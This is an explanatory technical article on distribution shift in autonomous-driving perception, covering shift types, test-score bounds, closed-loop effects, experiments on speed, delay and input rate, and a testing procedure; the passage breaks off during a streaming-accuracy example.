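# Distribution shift in driving perception: when live sensor input differs from the training data

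## What a driving perception system receives and what distribution shift is

A driving perception system is the part of a driverless car or delivery robot that turns sensor measurements into a description of where the road runs, which objects are nearby and how each is moving. Machine-learning models produce most of this description. Developers fit a model to recorded sensor data and to labels that give the correct output for each recording. While the vehicle operates, the model receives an input stream, the time-ordered sequence of measurements from the sensors. Distribution shift is any difference between training and operation in the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs. New inputs may appear, familiar ones may become more or less common, or the correct output for an input may change. Some shifts are harmless, but others cause a detector to miss a pedestrian it would have found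 in the recordings.

### From the sensor to the planner

A camera records a grid of colour and brightness values, one frame at a time. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a point cloud, the set of 3D positions where the pulses hit something. Radar uses radio waves and also measures speed. The sixth-generation system from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views up to 500 m (Waymo, 2024). According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the sensors complement each other because cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights, lidar supplies the geometry, and radar keeps working through heavy rain, fog and dust.

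Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. The camera exposes a frame, and an image processor corrects colour and exposure, reduces noise and often shrinks the picture to the size that the model takes. A different camera, normalisation or post-processing can make live data differ from development data, according to *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). A detector, usually a neural network, then outputs boxes, each with a class, a position and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one moving pedestrian and estimates her velocity. It can bridge a short gap in detections, but Abrecht and colleagues point out that detections that come and go between nearly identical frames make tracking harder. Finally, a planner predicts where she will walk and chooses a path, and a controller turns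 the path into braking and steering. Everyone in the scene keeps moving during the delay, which is the time from when the sensor measures the scene to when the result is in use.

A single-frame model processes each camera frame or lidar sweep alone. A multi-frame model processes several at once, or carries an internal memory forward, so it can use motion. Unless it also receives timestamps, its speed estimates rely on frames being as far apart as they were in training. If it was trained on frames 50 ms apart and an object moves half a metre between two frames, it will estimate a speed of 10 m/s, even if the frames are actually 100 ms apart and the true speed is 5 m/s.

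Many vehicles no longer keep these stages fully separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate onboard layer checks. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, using end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Testers can find errors in a staged system by comparing its list of objects with those actually present, but a pure end-to-end system's errors may be visible only in its driving.

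### Input rate, input size and frequency of occurrence

Input rate is the number of measurements per second that reach the model. Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RGB-Event Object Detection Across Operating Frequencies* that at 20 Hz, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 69 cm in the 50 ms between measurements.

Input size is the amount of data in each measurement, including the number of sensors, the number of pixels or lidar points, and how many of those pixels or points fall on an object. It differs between vehicles in the same fleet and between objects in the same scene. Waymo now uses 17-megapixel cameras and rearranges its sensors for each vehicle model (Waymo, 2026). *GA-EIRFS* (Ahmed, Álvarez Casado and colleagues, 2026) reports that in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, labelled cars contain an average of 98.1 lidar points, bicycles 16.9 and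 pedestrians 11.7.

Frequency of occurrence is how often a kind of object, event or condition appears. The nuScenes training data contain 339,949 labelled cars and 8,185 labelled bicycles, a ratio of 41.5 to 1. *SemLT3D* (2026) describes this long tail in driving data generally, where cars and adults are common but children, strollers and emergency vehicles are rare, and failing to detect one of these rare objects can be catastrophic.

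Researchers use "frequency" for two of these quantities, input rate and frequency of occurrence, so "accuracy at low frequency" could refer to a slow stream or to a rare object. Shi and colleagues use it for input rate. They work with event cameras, whose pixels each report a change in brightness as it happens, so a detector can issue results between ordinary frames. Their "operating frequency" is the rate of those results. At 180 Hz, the detector receives a new 5.6 ms window of events for each decision, but the ordinary camera still delivers 20 frames per second, so nine decisions share one frame. Ahmed and colleagues use "frequency" for the share of frames or boxes that contain a class.

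### A sample input specification

A team has to write down the intended input before it can recognise when live input differs from it. The values below are for an imaginary shuttle in a town. A real team would take its values from its training data and its own tests.

| Item | Permitted input | Example outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame interval | 50 ms, ±5 ms | One dropped frame, which leaves a gap of 100 ms |
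| Maximum delay | 150 ms from exposure to use by the planner | A hot processor that needs 200 ms |
| Resolution | 1920 × 1080 pixels | The same picture at 960 × 540 |
| Sensor layout | One forward camera 1.6 m above the road with a 60° horizontal view; one 32-beam roof lidar | The same sensors on a knee-high robot |
| Pedestrian size | At least 40 pixels tall | A 1.7 m adult more than about 70 m away |
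| Operating domain | Town streets up to 50 km/h, by day or under street lighting, dry or in light rain | Snow, or an unlit country road |

The items depend on each other. An object's height in pixels equals its real height times the camera's focal length in pixels, divided by its distance. This camera has a focal length of about 1,660 pixels, so an adult is 40 pixels tall at about 70 m, and a 1.1 m child is 40 pixels tall at about 46 m. Halving the resolution halves both distances.

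The operating domain, which standards call the operational design domain, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that the system's approval covers. It describes the world, but the model receives pixels and points, so Abrecht and colleagues separate the distribution of scenes from the distribution of sensor data. As a sensor ages, for example, its data changes even on a street that the approval still covers. The training data can also cover parts of the operating domain poorly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign from the few training images that contain it. A vehicle that checks only its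 location and the weather will not flag the rare sign.

### How testers score detection and driving

Mean average precision (mAP) is the standard score for a detector. The tester matches predicted boxes to real objects by how much the boxes overlap or, in nuScenes, by the distance between their centres. Precision is the share of predictions that match an object, and recall is the share of objects that have a matching prediction. As the tester lowers the confidence threshold, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises precision across recall levels for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes, on a scale from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100.

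A single mean can hide large differences between classes. In one run by Ahmed and colleagues, the lidar detector CenterPoint, trained without rebalancing rare classes, reached an mAP of 0.552, but its five most frequent classes averaged 0.712 and bicycles reached 0.306. mAP also gives a pedestrian 5 m ahead no more weight than one far away, although the near one matters more for braking.

Testers compute mAP on recordings. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the model's outputs don't affect the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the outputs move the vehicle and so determine the model's next inputs. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) notes that closed-loop tests are mostly run in simulators for safety.

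### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for the input and Y for the correct output. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a car's night images, a pedestrian's pixels are darker and noisier, but the correct output is still "pedestrian". Strictly, this holds only if the image contains enough information to determine the correct output.

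In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. The example from Sinha and colleagues is a pedestrian detector that moves to a country with more pedestrians, who look just like those in the training data. Errors can still increase. Suppose every image patch shows either a pedestrian or a post, and a blurred upright shape appears in 20% of pedestrian patches and 2% of post patches. If pedestrians make up 5% of patches, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.20 × 0.05 / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.34 that the shape is a pedestrian. If they make up 20%, the probability is 0.71. A model that learned the first probability will classify the shape as a post, although it is now more likely to be a pedestrian.

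In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes and, in the pure case, P(X) stays the same. The correct label for electric scooter riders could change in this way. Abrecht and colleagues observe that many detection datasets do not contain these riders, and that a detector would generally classify one as a pedestrian. If the operator later gives riders their own class because they move faster than people on foot, the correct output for the same image changes.

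Authors use different names for the same shift, so comparing formulas is safer. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving*, call label shift "target shift". Zhou (2022), in *Open-environment Machine Learning*, defines the related "prior probability shift" with P(Y|X) held fixed instead of P(X|Y). That definition rules out the effect in the pedestrian-and-post calculation.

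Real changes usually involve more than one kind of shift. Hodge and colleagues list a car designed for US roads and imported to the UK as a cause of covariate shift, since vehicle types, weather and road layout all differ. The move also causes a concept shift, because the lane to the left of the centre line carries oncoming traffic in the US but is the car's own lane in the UK. Ullrich and colleagues conclude that in practice recognising a shift matters more than naming its kind. That is reasonable for raising an alarm, but the right repair depends on the kind of shift. For example, correcting the assumed share of pedestrians can fix a label shift but won't help if the camera images are too dark.

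### What a good test score bounds

Let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1 that measures how wrong the model f is on one input. Its expected loss in training conditions and in operation is

R_train(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_train

R_op(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P_op

Developers usually hold back part of their recordings as a test set, so the test set is a sample from P_train. If it contains n independent examples, then by Hoeffding's inequality, R_train is at most the measured average loss plus √(ln 20 / (2n)) with 95% confidence. This bound alone does not limit the average loss under P_op.

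The two losses can be far apart. Suppose a detector errs on 2% of daytime frames and 30% of night frames, and 5% of the recordings come from the night. Then R_train = 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 3.4%. A delivery service that does half its driving at night has R_op = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 16%. The model is the same and the test was run properly, but the share of night driving differs. Reporting the loss separately for day and night would have exposed the problem, provided that someone thought to separate them and that the recorded nights resemble the ones in service. Separate reporting can't expose a problem in a condition that is absent from the recordings, because that condition's share of P_train is zero and the loss there has no effect on the test score.

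Even without distribution shift, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set barely covered, as Sinha and colleagues stress. Conversely, an out-of-distribution input (one unlike the training data by some stated measure) need not cause an error.

### Why successive frames are not independent

The bound above requires independent examples, but frames in a driving recording are not independent. Two frames 50 ms apart show almost the same street. *On the challenges to learn from Natural Data Streams* (Borghi, Graffieti and Maltoni, 2023) describes such streams as strongly correlated over short periods, with larger changes in light, weather or road type occurring over longer ones.

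The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 labelled frames from 150 scenes. If the frames were independent, n would be 6,019 and the margin √(ln 20 / 2n) would be 1.6 percentage points. If all frames of a scene succeeded or failed together, n would be 150 and the margin would be 10 points. The true margin lies between these and depends on how long the errors last. A false alarm from sensor noise may vanish in the next frame, while an error caused by a pedestrian's unfamiliar costume can last the whole scene.

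Correlation between frames can also inflate the test score. When developers randomly split individual frames between training and test sets, near-copies of training frames end up in the test set. Abrecht and colleagues call this leakage and cite Cityscapes as a dataset that avoids it, because its creators assigned each city to a single split.

The grouping of errors matters as much as their number. A detector that misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames may miss one frame in every hundred, which a tracker can bridge, or twenty in a row once every 2,000 frames. At 20 Hz, twenty missed frames leave the pedestrian undetected for one second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m.

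### How the vehicle's own actions change its input

If a detector reports a pedestrian late, the car brakes late, and the following frames show her closer, larger and from a different angle than if it had braked sooner. The chosen speed also affects how much the scene changes between frames. P_op therefore depends on the model in use, and a new version of the model will produce a somewhat different input stream on the same streets. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) expresses this as a difference between the distribution of situations that an expert driver reached, used in open-loop tests, and the distribution that the model itself brings about, used in closed-loop tests.

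In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ordinary turns at junctions. They ran driving models in simulators that rebuild real recorded scenes and render each new view from wherever the model has steered the car. When the car was at positions a human driver had reached, one model, garage, planned paths that left a 1 m corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames inside a junction. When garage drove on from its own positions, the figure was 12%. Across four models, 86–95% of planned turns succeeded on recorded frames. When the same models drove the car themselves (closed loop), they completed only 9–68% of turns, even though the rule for success was more lenient. Rotating the car by just 4° at the junction entry, toward the side on which each model was vulnerable, made the model fail a fifth to a third of the turns it otherwise passed.

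The experiment tested whole driving models, so it does not show how much of the loss is due to perception. Poor simulation is unlikely to explain the loss, since replays of the human drives passed 88–100% of the turns, and Gao and colleagues found that rendering flaws did not account for the failures they examined.

Open-loop scores can still help a developer choose between driving methods. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for eight methods and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between a safety-based open-loop score and a closed-loop driving score. For the older open-loop measure, distance from the human path, it found no significant correlation among seven methods. Eight methods is a small sample, and even a correct ranking does not give a method's failure rate on the road. Every method compared could fail far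 more often than a developer would expect from its open-loop score.

### The open environment

Zhou uses "open environment" for settings where the set of classes, the available features, the data distribution and the objective can change, although learning methods normally treat them as fixed. For a vehicle on public roads, it means conditions that the developer can neither control nor list in full. A warehouse operator can fix the lighting and ban unknown objects, but the shuttle's developer can't do either in a town.

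Zhou argues that generating examples of possible changes and training a large model on all of them works only for changes whose nature the developer knows or can at least estimate. Describing the operating domain in detail has the same limit. A developer can specify an intersection by its lanes, lights and road users, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that the combinations become practically infinite once the description has to include illumination, texture and finally pixels. They treat the operating domain as a coarse guide for collecting data, and recommend recording in varied real conditions so that the data also includes details nobody specified.

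The environment also keeps changing after the recordings are complete. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) reports differences between successive weeks of real road tests. In some weeks the routes contained more U-turns, or large vehicles cut in more often, and temporary roadworks made the test cars slow down repeatedly at the same place. A developer could have listed any of these in advance, but it is much harder to predict which will occur in a given week and in what proportions, and P_op depends on those proportions.

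## Testing a change in input rate

When the input rate falls, the vehicle travels further between one frame and the next. At speed v, with a time Δt between frames, it travels

d = v × Δt

At 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 10 frames per second, the distance d between frames is 1 m. At 5 frames per second, d is 2 m, the same as for a vehicle driving at 20 m/s with the original frame rate. A model trained on frames 1 m apart can therefore receive frames 2 m apart because the frame rate dropped or because the vehicle sped up.

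Public datasets already differ in d, the distance the car travels between frames. In *More Camera Frames, Better Driving?*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) calculated an average d of 0.42 m for nuScenes at 12 frames per second, 0.58 m for Waymo's dataset at 10, and 0.69 m for PAVE at 20. PAVE has the highest frame rate but also the largest d, because it was recorded mostly on motorways, with cars averaging 13.75 m/s.

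Lowering the frame rate and speeding up the vehicle have the same effect only on the fixed parts of the scene. Halving the frame rate also doubles how far a cyclist moves between frames, but doubling the vehicle's speed does not. Faster driving adds motion blur because the camera moves farther during each exposure, while dropping every second frame leaves the blur in the remaining frames unchanged.

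A single-frame model receives the same kind of picture at any frame rate. A multi-frame model that stacks three frames covers 100 ms of motion at 20 frames per second and 200 ms at 10, so if it was trained at 20, edges and objects shift further across the stack at 10 than they did in training. A recurrent model updates its memory once per frame, whatever the time between frames. If it keeps 90% of a remembered value at each update, 12% remains after one second at 20 frames per second, 35% at 10 and 1.5% at 40. An outdated position therefore lingers at the low rate, while the memory of a pedestrian hidden behind a van fades too soon at the high rate.

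### A model car at two speeds

Tampuu, Uduste and Roosild (2023), in *Combating the Effects of Speed and Delays in End-to-End Self-Driving*, measured how a change in d affects real driving. They drove a 1:10 scale car on a 17 m indoor track, with one camera recording 20 frames per second. A neural network controlled only the steering. A "teacher" network drove the car to collect about 20,000 frames at each of two speeds, with average laps of 24.25 s and 14.85 s. The car moved 3.5 cm between frames in the slow recordings and 5.7 cm in the fast ones.

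They trained two models on each set, one using a single frame and the other using the last three. They then let each model steer at both speeds and counted collisions with the walls over ten laps.

| Model | Speed in training | Collisions when driving slowly | Collisions when driving fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame | Slow | 0 | 10 |
| Single-frame | Fast | 16 | 2 |
| Three-frame | Slow | 0 | 20 |
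| Three-frame | Fast | 19 | 8 |

Every model did worse at the unfamiliar speed, even when that speed was slower and apparently easier. The collision rates per lap are less certain than this pattern, because the master's thesis behind this experiment, *Driving Speed as a Hidden Factor Behind Distribution Shift* (Roosild, 2022), gives the same counts for two ten-lap trials. That would halve the collisions per lap in every row.

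Testing only on recorded data would have missed one of these failures. On recordings, the fast-trained three-frame model had nearly the same average steering error at its training speed (0.0612) as at the slow speed (0.0614), but when it actually drove, its collisions rose from 8 to 19. Tampuu and colleagues explain that all their models steered less sharply than the teacher, which suits slow driving and so reduced the error measured on slow recordings.

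Developers often run a new system slowly at first for safety. The Tartu researchers had tested a full-size car at 0.5 to 0.8 times the speed of the human driver who recorded its training data. A model that drives well at its training speed can fail such a test. Slowing down as a safety response changes the input in the same way.

### Two kinds of shift in the same experiment

A steering command takes time to act, so the car has to start turning some distance before the corner. That distance is the delay times the speed. With a total delay of 200 ms, for example, it would be 14 cm for the slow car and 23 cm for the fast one. For a picture taken 20 cm before the corner, the correct command would therefore be "straight on" at the slow speed and "turn" at the fast speed. Single frames look almost identical at the two speeds, so this is a concept shift. The crashes fit this explanation. Models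 trained at the slow speed turned too late when driving fast and hit the outer wall, while models trained at the fast speed cut the corner when driving slowly and hit the inner wall.

The three-frame models also faced a covariate shift. The mean squared difference between the pixels of successive frames was 22.4 in the slow data and 38.2 in the fast data. To check whether this affected the network, Tampuu and colleagues recorded the 256 activations in its second-to-last layer and measured how far each new input lay from its five nearest neighbours in the training data. They then calculated the AUROC, the probability that a random input from the unfamiliar speed lies further away than a random one from the familiar speed. It ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. With their best distance measure, the AUROC was 0.91 for slow-trained models and 0.83 for fast-trained ones.

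A repeat of the test used slow recordings with alternate frames skipped, because lighting and blur could have differed between the two sets of recordings. It paired each original input, such as frames 1, 2 and 3, with one that skipped alternate frames, such as 1, 3 and 5. The inputs with skipped frames were further from the training data than the originals for every model and distance measure (p < 10⁻²⁰).

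The skipped frames isolate input rate better than the other tests in Roosild's study, because they reproduce a camera running at 10 frames per second on the same drive. They raised the average steering error from 0.071 to 0.077, or 8%. Real fast driving raised the error by 46% for the three-frame model trained on slow driving. This rough comparison suggests that most of the added error in fast driving came from the change in correct steering commands rather than from the wider gaps between frames. Another distance measure separated the skipped-frame inputs from normal ones almost perfectly, so an alarm based on it would have gone off on nearly every skipped-frame input, even though the error rose by only 8%.

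Which of the two shifts dominates for a detector depends on what it outputs. The correct box around a pedestrian in the latest frame is the same at any input rate, so a multi-frame detector that predicts boxes faces mainly a covariate shift. If it predicts her velocity without timestamps, a change in rate alone causes a concept shift, because the same two frames correspond to a different speed at each rate. The published version of the model-car study, *The Effects of Speed and Delays on Test-Time Performance of End-to-End Self-Driving*, argues that the covariate shift will affect every multi-frame model, including those used for perception, although its experiments tested only steering.

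### Adding delay to the model car

In a second experiment, the team trained single-frame models on a skilled human's driving at 8.3 s per lap, about 2 m/s. The onboard computer needed 24 ms to turn a frame into a command, and the team added delay in 25 ms steps. They also trained versions that paired each frame with the human's steering command from 50, 100, 150 or 200 ms later. For each combination of model and added delay, they raised the speed until the car crashed regularly, then reduced it slightly and timed about 25 laps.

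| Delay | Same-time commands | 50 ms later | 100 ms later | 150 ms later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | 8.5 s | 7.4 s | No clean lap | No clean lap |
| 49 ms | 8.6 s | 7.8 s | 8.0 s | No clean lap |
| 74 ms | 10.1 s | 9.1 s | 8.5 s | No clean lap |
| 99 ms | 11.5 s | 10.5 s | 9.4 s | 8.1 s |
| 124 ms | 12.5 s | 11.3 s | 10.6 s | 9.1 s |

The team counted laps of up to about 9.1 s as driving at training speed. The baseline reached this speed with delays of 24 and 49 ms but not with 74 ms, when the car travelled 15 cm before each command took effect, on a track 60 to 80 cm wide. A version trained on the commands the human gave 50 ms later reached training speed even with a 74 ms delay, and it was faster than the baseline at every delay. Training on commands from too far ahead made the driving worse. With a 24 ms delay, the 100 ms version acted 76 ms before the human would have and could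 not complete a clean lap at any speed. The 200 ms version failed at every delay.

The car started processing a new frame only after sending the previous command, so a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second. At a delay of 124 ms, it could make at most eight. The experiment cannot separate the loss caused by late commands from the loss caused by infrequent ones.

Both experiments used one small car on one track, driven in one direction, with networks small enough to run on a hobby computer. Each row of the collision table describes a single trained model, and in the delay experiment a person judged when the car had reached its limit. A full-size vehicle should face less concept shift if its model outputs a path and a separate controller does the steering, because the right path changes little with speed. The experiments show that an unfamiliar speed can make a good model crash,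 but their collision counts can't be used to predict how often a driverless taxi would crash.

### What happens when event cameras run faster

Most research that trains a detector at one input rate and tests it at another uses event cameras. These cameras record each change in brightness as an event, with the pixel's position, the time and whether the brightness rose or fell. Software collects the events from a short window of time into an image-like grid and passes the grid to the detector. The recording is almost continuous in time, so researchers can cut it into windows of any length to get several input rates from one drive.

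Raising the input rate shortens each window of event-camera data, which makes each input sparser. A window lasts 50 ms at 20 Hz and 5 ms at 200 Hz, so in steady motion it contains about a tenth as many events at the higher rate. A parked car seen from a stationary vehicle produces almost no events, so the detector has to retain information about it from earlier windows. Each frame from an ordinary camera, by contrast, shows the whole scene at any rate.

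In *State Space Models for Event Cameras*, Zubić, Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2024) trained detectors at 20 Hz and tested them at up to 200 Hz. The table gives mAP on Gen1, a driving dataset with 39 hours of event recordings. RVT and GET are earlier detectors with conventional recurrent memory, and S5 is the paper's new detector.

| Detector | 20 Hz | 40 Hz | 80 Hz | 100 Hz | 200 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
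| RVT | 47.16 | 35.13 | 21.98 | 18.61 | 8.35 |
| GET | 47.90 | 34.15 | 19.97 | 15.13 | 5.35 |
| S5 | 47.71 | 46.44 | 45.08 | 42.49 | 39.84 |

The three models perform nearly equally at the training rate of 20 Hz, so a test at that rate alone would give no reason to prefer one. Averaged over the four higher rates and a second dataset, S5 lost 3.76 points, RVT 21.25 and GET 24.53. S5 lost more than its average at the highest rate, almost 8 points on Gen1.

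### Rescaling the model's time step

S5 holds up better because its memory follows an equation in continuous time, called a state-space model:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

Here u is the input, x is the memory, and A and B are matrices that the model learns. A computer has to work in steps, so the software converts the equation into an update for a step of length Δ:

x_k = Āx_(k−1) + B̄u_k

If the input stays constant during each step, Ā = exp(AΔ) and B̄ = A⁻¹(exp(AΔ) − I)B, where I is the identity matrix. When the input rate doubles, the software halves Δ and recalculates Ā and B̄ from the same learned A and B.

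If the model has a single memory value and A is −2.1 per second, it keeps exp(−2.1 × 0.05) = 90% of its memory per step at 20 Hz. At 40 Hz, Δ is 0.025 s and the model keeps 94.9% per step, or 90% after two steps, so its memory fades at the same speed in seconds. The conventional recurrent model described earlier would keep 90% per step at both rates, so its memory would fade twice as fast at 40 Hz.

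This works only if the software has the current rate. Zubić and colleagues gave S5 the correct ratio at each rate, whereas RVT ran without adjustment. On a vehicle, the software would have to calculate the ratio from the sensor's timestamps. If a camera slows down and the software still uses 50 ms as the time between frames, a state-space model makes the same error as any other model.

Rescaling can also expose aliasing faults. Parts of the memory can oscillate, and samples taken 20 times per second can represent only oscillations of up to 10 cycles per second, which is half the sampling rate and is called the Nyquist limit. A component that oscillates at 15 cycles per second produces the same samples as one at 5, so training at 20 Hz cannot distinguish them. At 40 Hz the limit rises to 20 cycles per second, and the faster oscillation, which training never corrected, appears in the output.

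Zubić and colleagues prevent this with a band limit. They set the output weight to zero for every component that completes more than α/2 cycles per training step. Setting α = 1 puts the cutoff at the Nyquist limit, but they found that α = 0.5 worked best, which removes everything above 5 cycles per second from a model trained at 20 Hz. Alternatively, they penalize the model during training for responding to fast oscillations. The two methods work about equally well. On the Gen1 validation data, the larger S5 model lost an average of 4.30 points with the band limit and 4.23 with the penalty.

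### Training across several input rates

Another approach is to train the model on several rates. This is difficult because people usually label event recordings only about 20 times per second. *FlexEvent* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2024) first trains a detector on short event windows that end at a labelled moment. It then runs this detector on the unlabelled windows in between, both forwards and backwards in time, and uses the confident detections that link into tracks of at least six steps as labels for further training. The detector also receives ordinary camera frames, which show stationary objects that produce few events.

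FlexEvent scored an mAP of 57.4 at 20 Hz, 56.5 at 90 Hz and 50.9 at 180 Hz. Lu and colleagues also tested its two parts, generated labels and camera frames, separately. At 180 Hz, the detector scored 22.9 with neither, 30.4 with only the generated labels and 49.2 with only the camera frames. Most of the robustness therefore came from the camera frames, and training on generated labels for more rates added a further 1.7 points. The reference labels at the higher rates are estimates, because Lu and colleagues interpolated object positions between labelled frames. Interpolation is less reliable for objects that appear suddenly, which are the ones a faster detector would help most with.

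Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency-Adaptive Low-Latency Object Detection Using Events and Frames*, trained their detector, FAOD, on events paired with camera frames from up to ten steps earlier. The labels stayed aligned with the events, so the detector learned to correct for the older frames. With camera frames at 5 Hz, raising the event rate from 25 to 200 Hz lowered FAOD's score by 1.5 points, compared with 14.5 for RVT and 3.7 for a version of the state-space model.

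A small loss in score can also be a bad sign. In the same test, the fusion detector ReNet scored 21.4 at every event rate. Its score had already fallen from 28.8 when its camera frames became old, and it barely used the events whose rate was changing. Testers should report the score at each rate alongside the loss.

*FATE* (Bhuian and Kang, 2026), one of two recent detectors that take these ideas further, uses only events, at rates up to 200 Hz. It describes the activity within each window with a smooth curve instead of fixed time slots, which suits short windows with few events. Training gradually introduces higher rates with generated labels, while still training the model on the human labels at the original rate.

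Shi and colleagues found that the released FlexEvent model lost 13.1 points between 20 and 180 Hz, and the variant with generated labels lost 6.4. Their own detector, ERA-Det, uses no generated labels. It weights the camera frame and the events separately for each part of the image, since a parked car is clear in the frame while a running pedestrian produces many events. This reduced the loss from 6.3 to 3.1 points, and ERA-Det scored 61.3 at 180 Hz. It still depends on a good camera frame from the last 50 ms, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform in a vehicle whose ordinary camera has slowed down.

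A developer with ordinary cameras can train a model on different frame rates by skipping frames. For each training example, the software picks a random spacing between frames, gives the model the actual time between them, and keeps the label of the latest frame, with velocities in metres per second. Roosild proposed training on several artificial speeds as future work. One encouraging sign is that the model car's teacher network, which had trained on several speeds, drove well enough at both speeds to record the data for the other networks.

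### Evidence from ordinary cameras

Recent studies with ordinary cameras mostly measure how many frames a model needs, not what happens when the rate changes after training. Liu and colleagues varied how densely they sampled training examples from the same drives, from 2 to 20 per second, but kept the spacing of frames within each example fixed. AutoVLA, a model with about 3 billion parameters, predicted the car's path best at the highest sampling rate tested on each dataset. Smaller models often did best at an intermediate rate or stopped improving as the rate increased.

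*VLM-AutoDrive* (2026) trained a vision-language model to recognise dangerous events in driving video. The model's overall accuracy was 40.9% at 1 frame per second, 65.7% at 15 and 76.3% at 30. For near-collisions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.03 to 0.76. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) tested models that watch driving video and alert the user to requested events, and found that frame rate had little effect. Reducing the rate from 2 frames per second to 1 changed the main score of six models by at most 3.7 points, and some did slightly better with fewer frames.

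The tasks probably explain the difference. A near-collision can begin and end between two frames a second apart, and no model can recover an event that the frames don't contain. The alerting models made only one decision per second at either rate, and one frame usually contained enough information for that decision. Following a cyclist through a junction is more like detecting a near-collision.

### A test procedure

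A model may score lower at a lower input rate because the input contains less information or because the model was trained on input at a different rate. Retraining can fix only the second problem, so the test should separate the two.

1. Record at the highest rate the sensor supports, and make slower versions by keeping every second or fourth frame. From a recording at 20 frames per second this gives 10 and 5. Score all versions on the frames they share, so that the objects, light and weather are identical. Start scoring after the same number of seconds in each version, to give any recurrent memory time to fill.

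2. Train a reference model at each lower rate. Suppose the deployed model scores 60 at 20 frames per second and 50 at 10, while a reference model trained at 10 scores 57 there. About 3 points of the loss then come from missing information and 7 from the mismatch.

3. Cross the input rate with vehicle speed. The table gives the distance between frames for each combination.

| Vehicle speed | 20 frames/s | 10 frames/s | 5 frames/s |
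|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |

In three combinations of speed and frame rate, the vehicle travels 1 m between frames. If the model does equally well in all three, the distance between frames probably explains most of the effect. If its performance differs, the tester should look at blur, the movement of other road users and the velocity estimates. Fast recordings tend to come from motorways and slow ones from towns, so the tester should compare recordings of the same route driven at several speeds, within the limits of the operating domain.

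4. Score velocity errors and runs of missed detections as well as mAP, and measure the runs in seconds. A tracker that needs three detections to confirm a pedestrian takes at least 100 ms from the first detection at 20 frames per second and 400 ms at 5. At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers 1 m in the first case and 4 m in the second, even if the detector never misses.

5. Make a few recordings with the camera actually set to the lower rate. Some cameras then expose each frame for longer, which adds blur that skipped frames do not have.

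6. Repeat the test in closed loop, first in a simulator and then on a closed track. Keep the delay constant while changing the input rate, and then change the delay alone, since the model-car experiment could not separate the two. Include runs at the speeds in the training data, because a model that fails at walking pace may drive well at its normal speed, and one that passes at walking pace may still turn too late at 50 km/h.

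## Testing delay, dropped frames and sensors that are out of step

A perception system can receive frames at the normal rate and still deliver its results too late. A longer delay does not change the frames, but it changes the correct output for each one, because the planner needs to know where a cyclist is when it uses the result. In that sense, a change in delay is a concept shift. Dropped frames widen the gaps between inputs, as a lower input rate does. Sensors that are out of step cause a covariate shift, because the model receives images and lidar points in combinations that did not occur in training.

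### Scoring each output against the present

A standard test compares the output for a frame with that frame's labels, so a detector that takes a full second per frame can score as well as one that takes 20 ms. In *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), Li, Wang and Ramanan proposed a measure called streaming accuracy. At each moment, the tester scores the model's latest finished output against the world as it is at that moment.

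Suppose a camera delivers 30 frames per second, one every 33 ms, and a detector needs 100 ms per frame. The detector starts on the frame from 0 ms and finishes at 100 ms. It skips the frames from 33 and 67 ms, takes the newest frame, from 100 ms, and finishes at 200 ms. Its first output is therefore the latest available at 100, 133 and 167 ms.

| Moment of scoring | Age of latest output | Error for a cyclist at 5 m/s | Error for a car at 15 m/s |
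|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100 ms | 0.50 m | 1.5 m |
| 133 ms | 133 ms | 0.67 m | 2.0 m |
| 167 ms | 167 ms | 0.83 m | 2.5 m |

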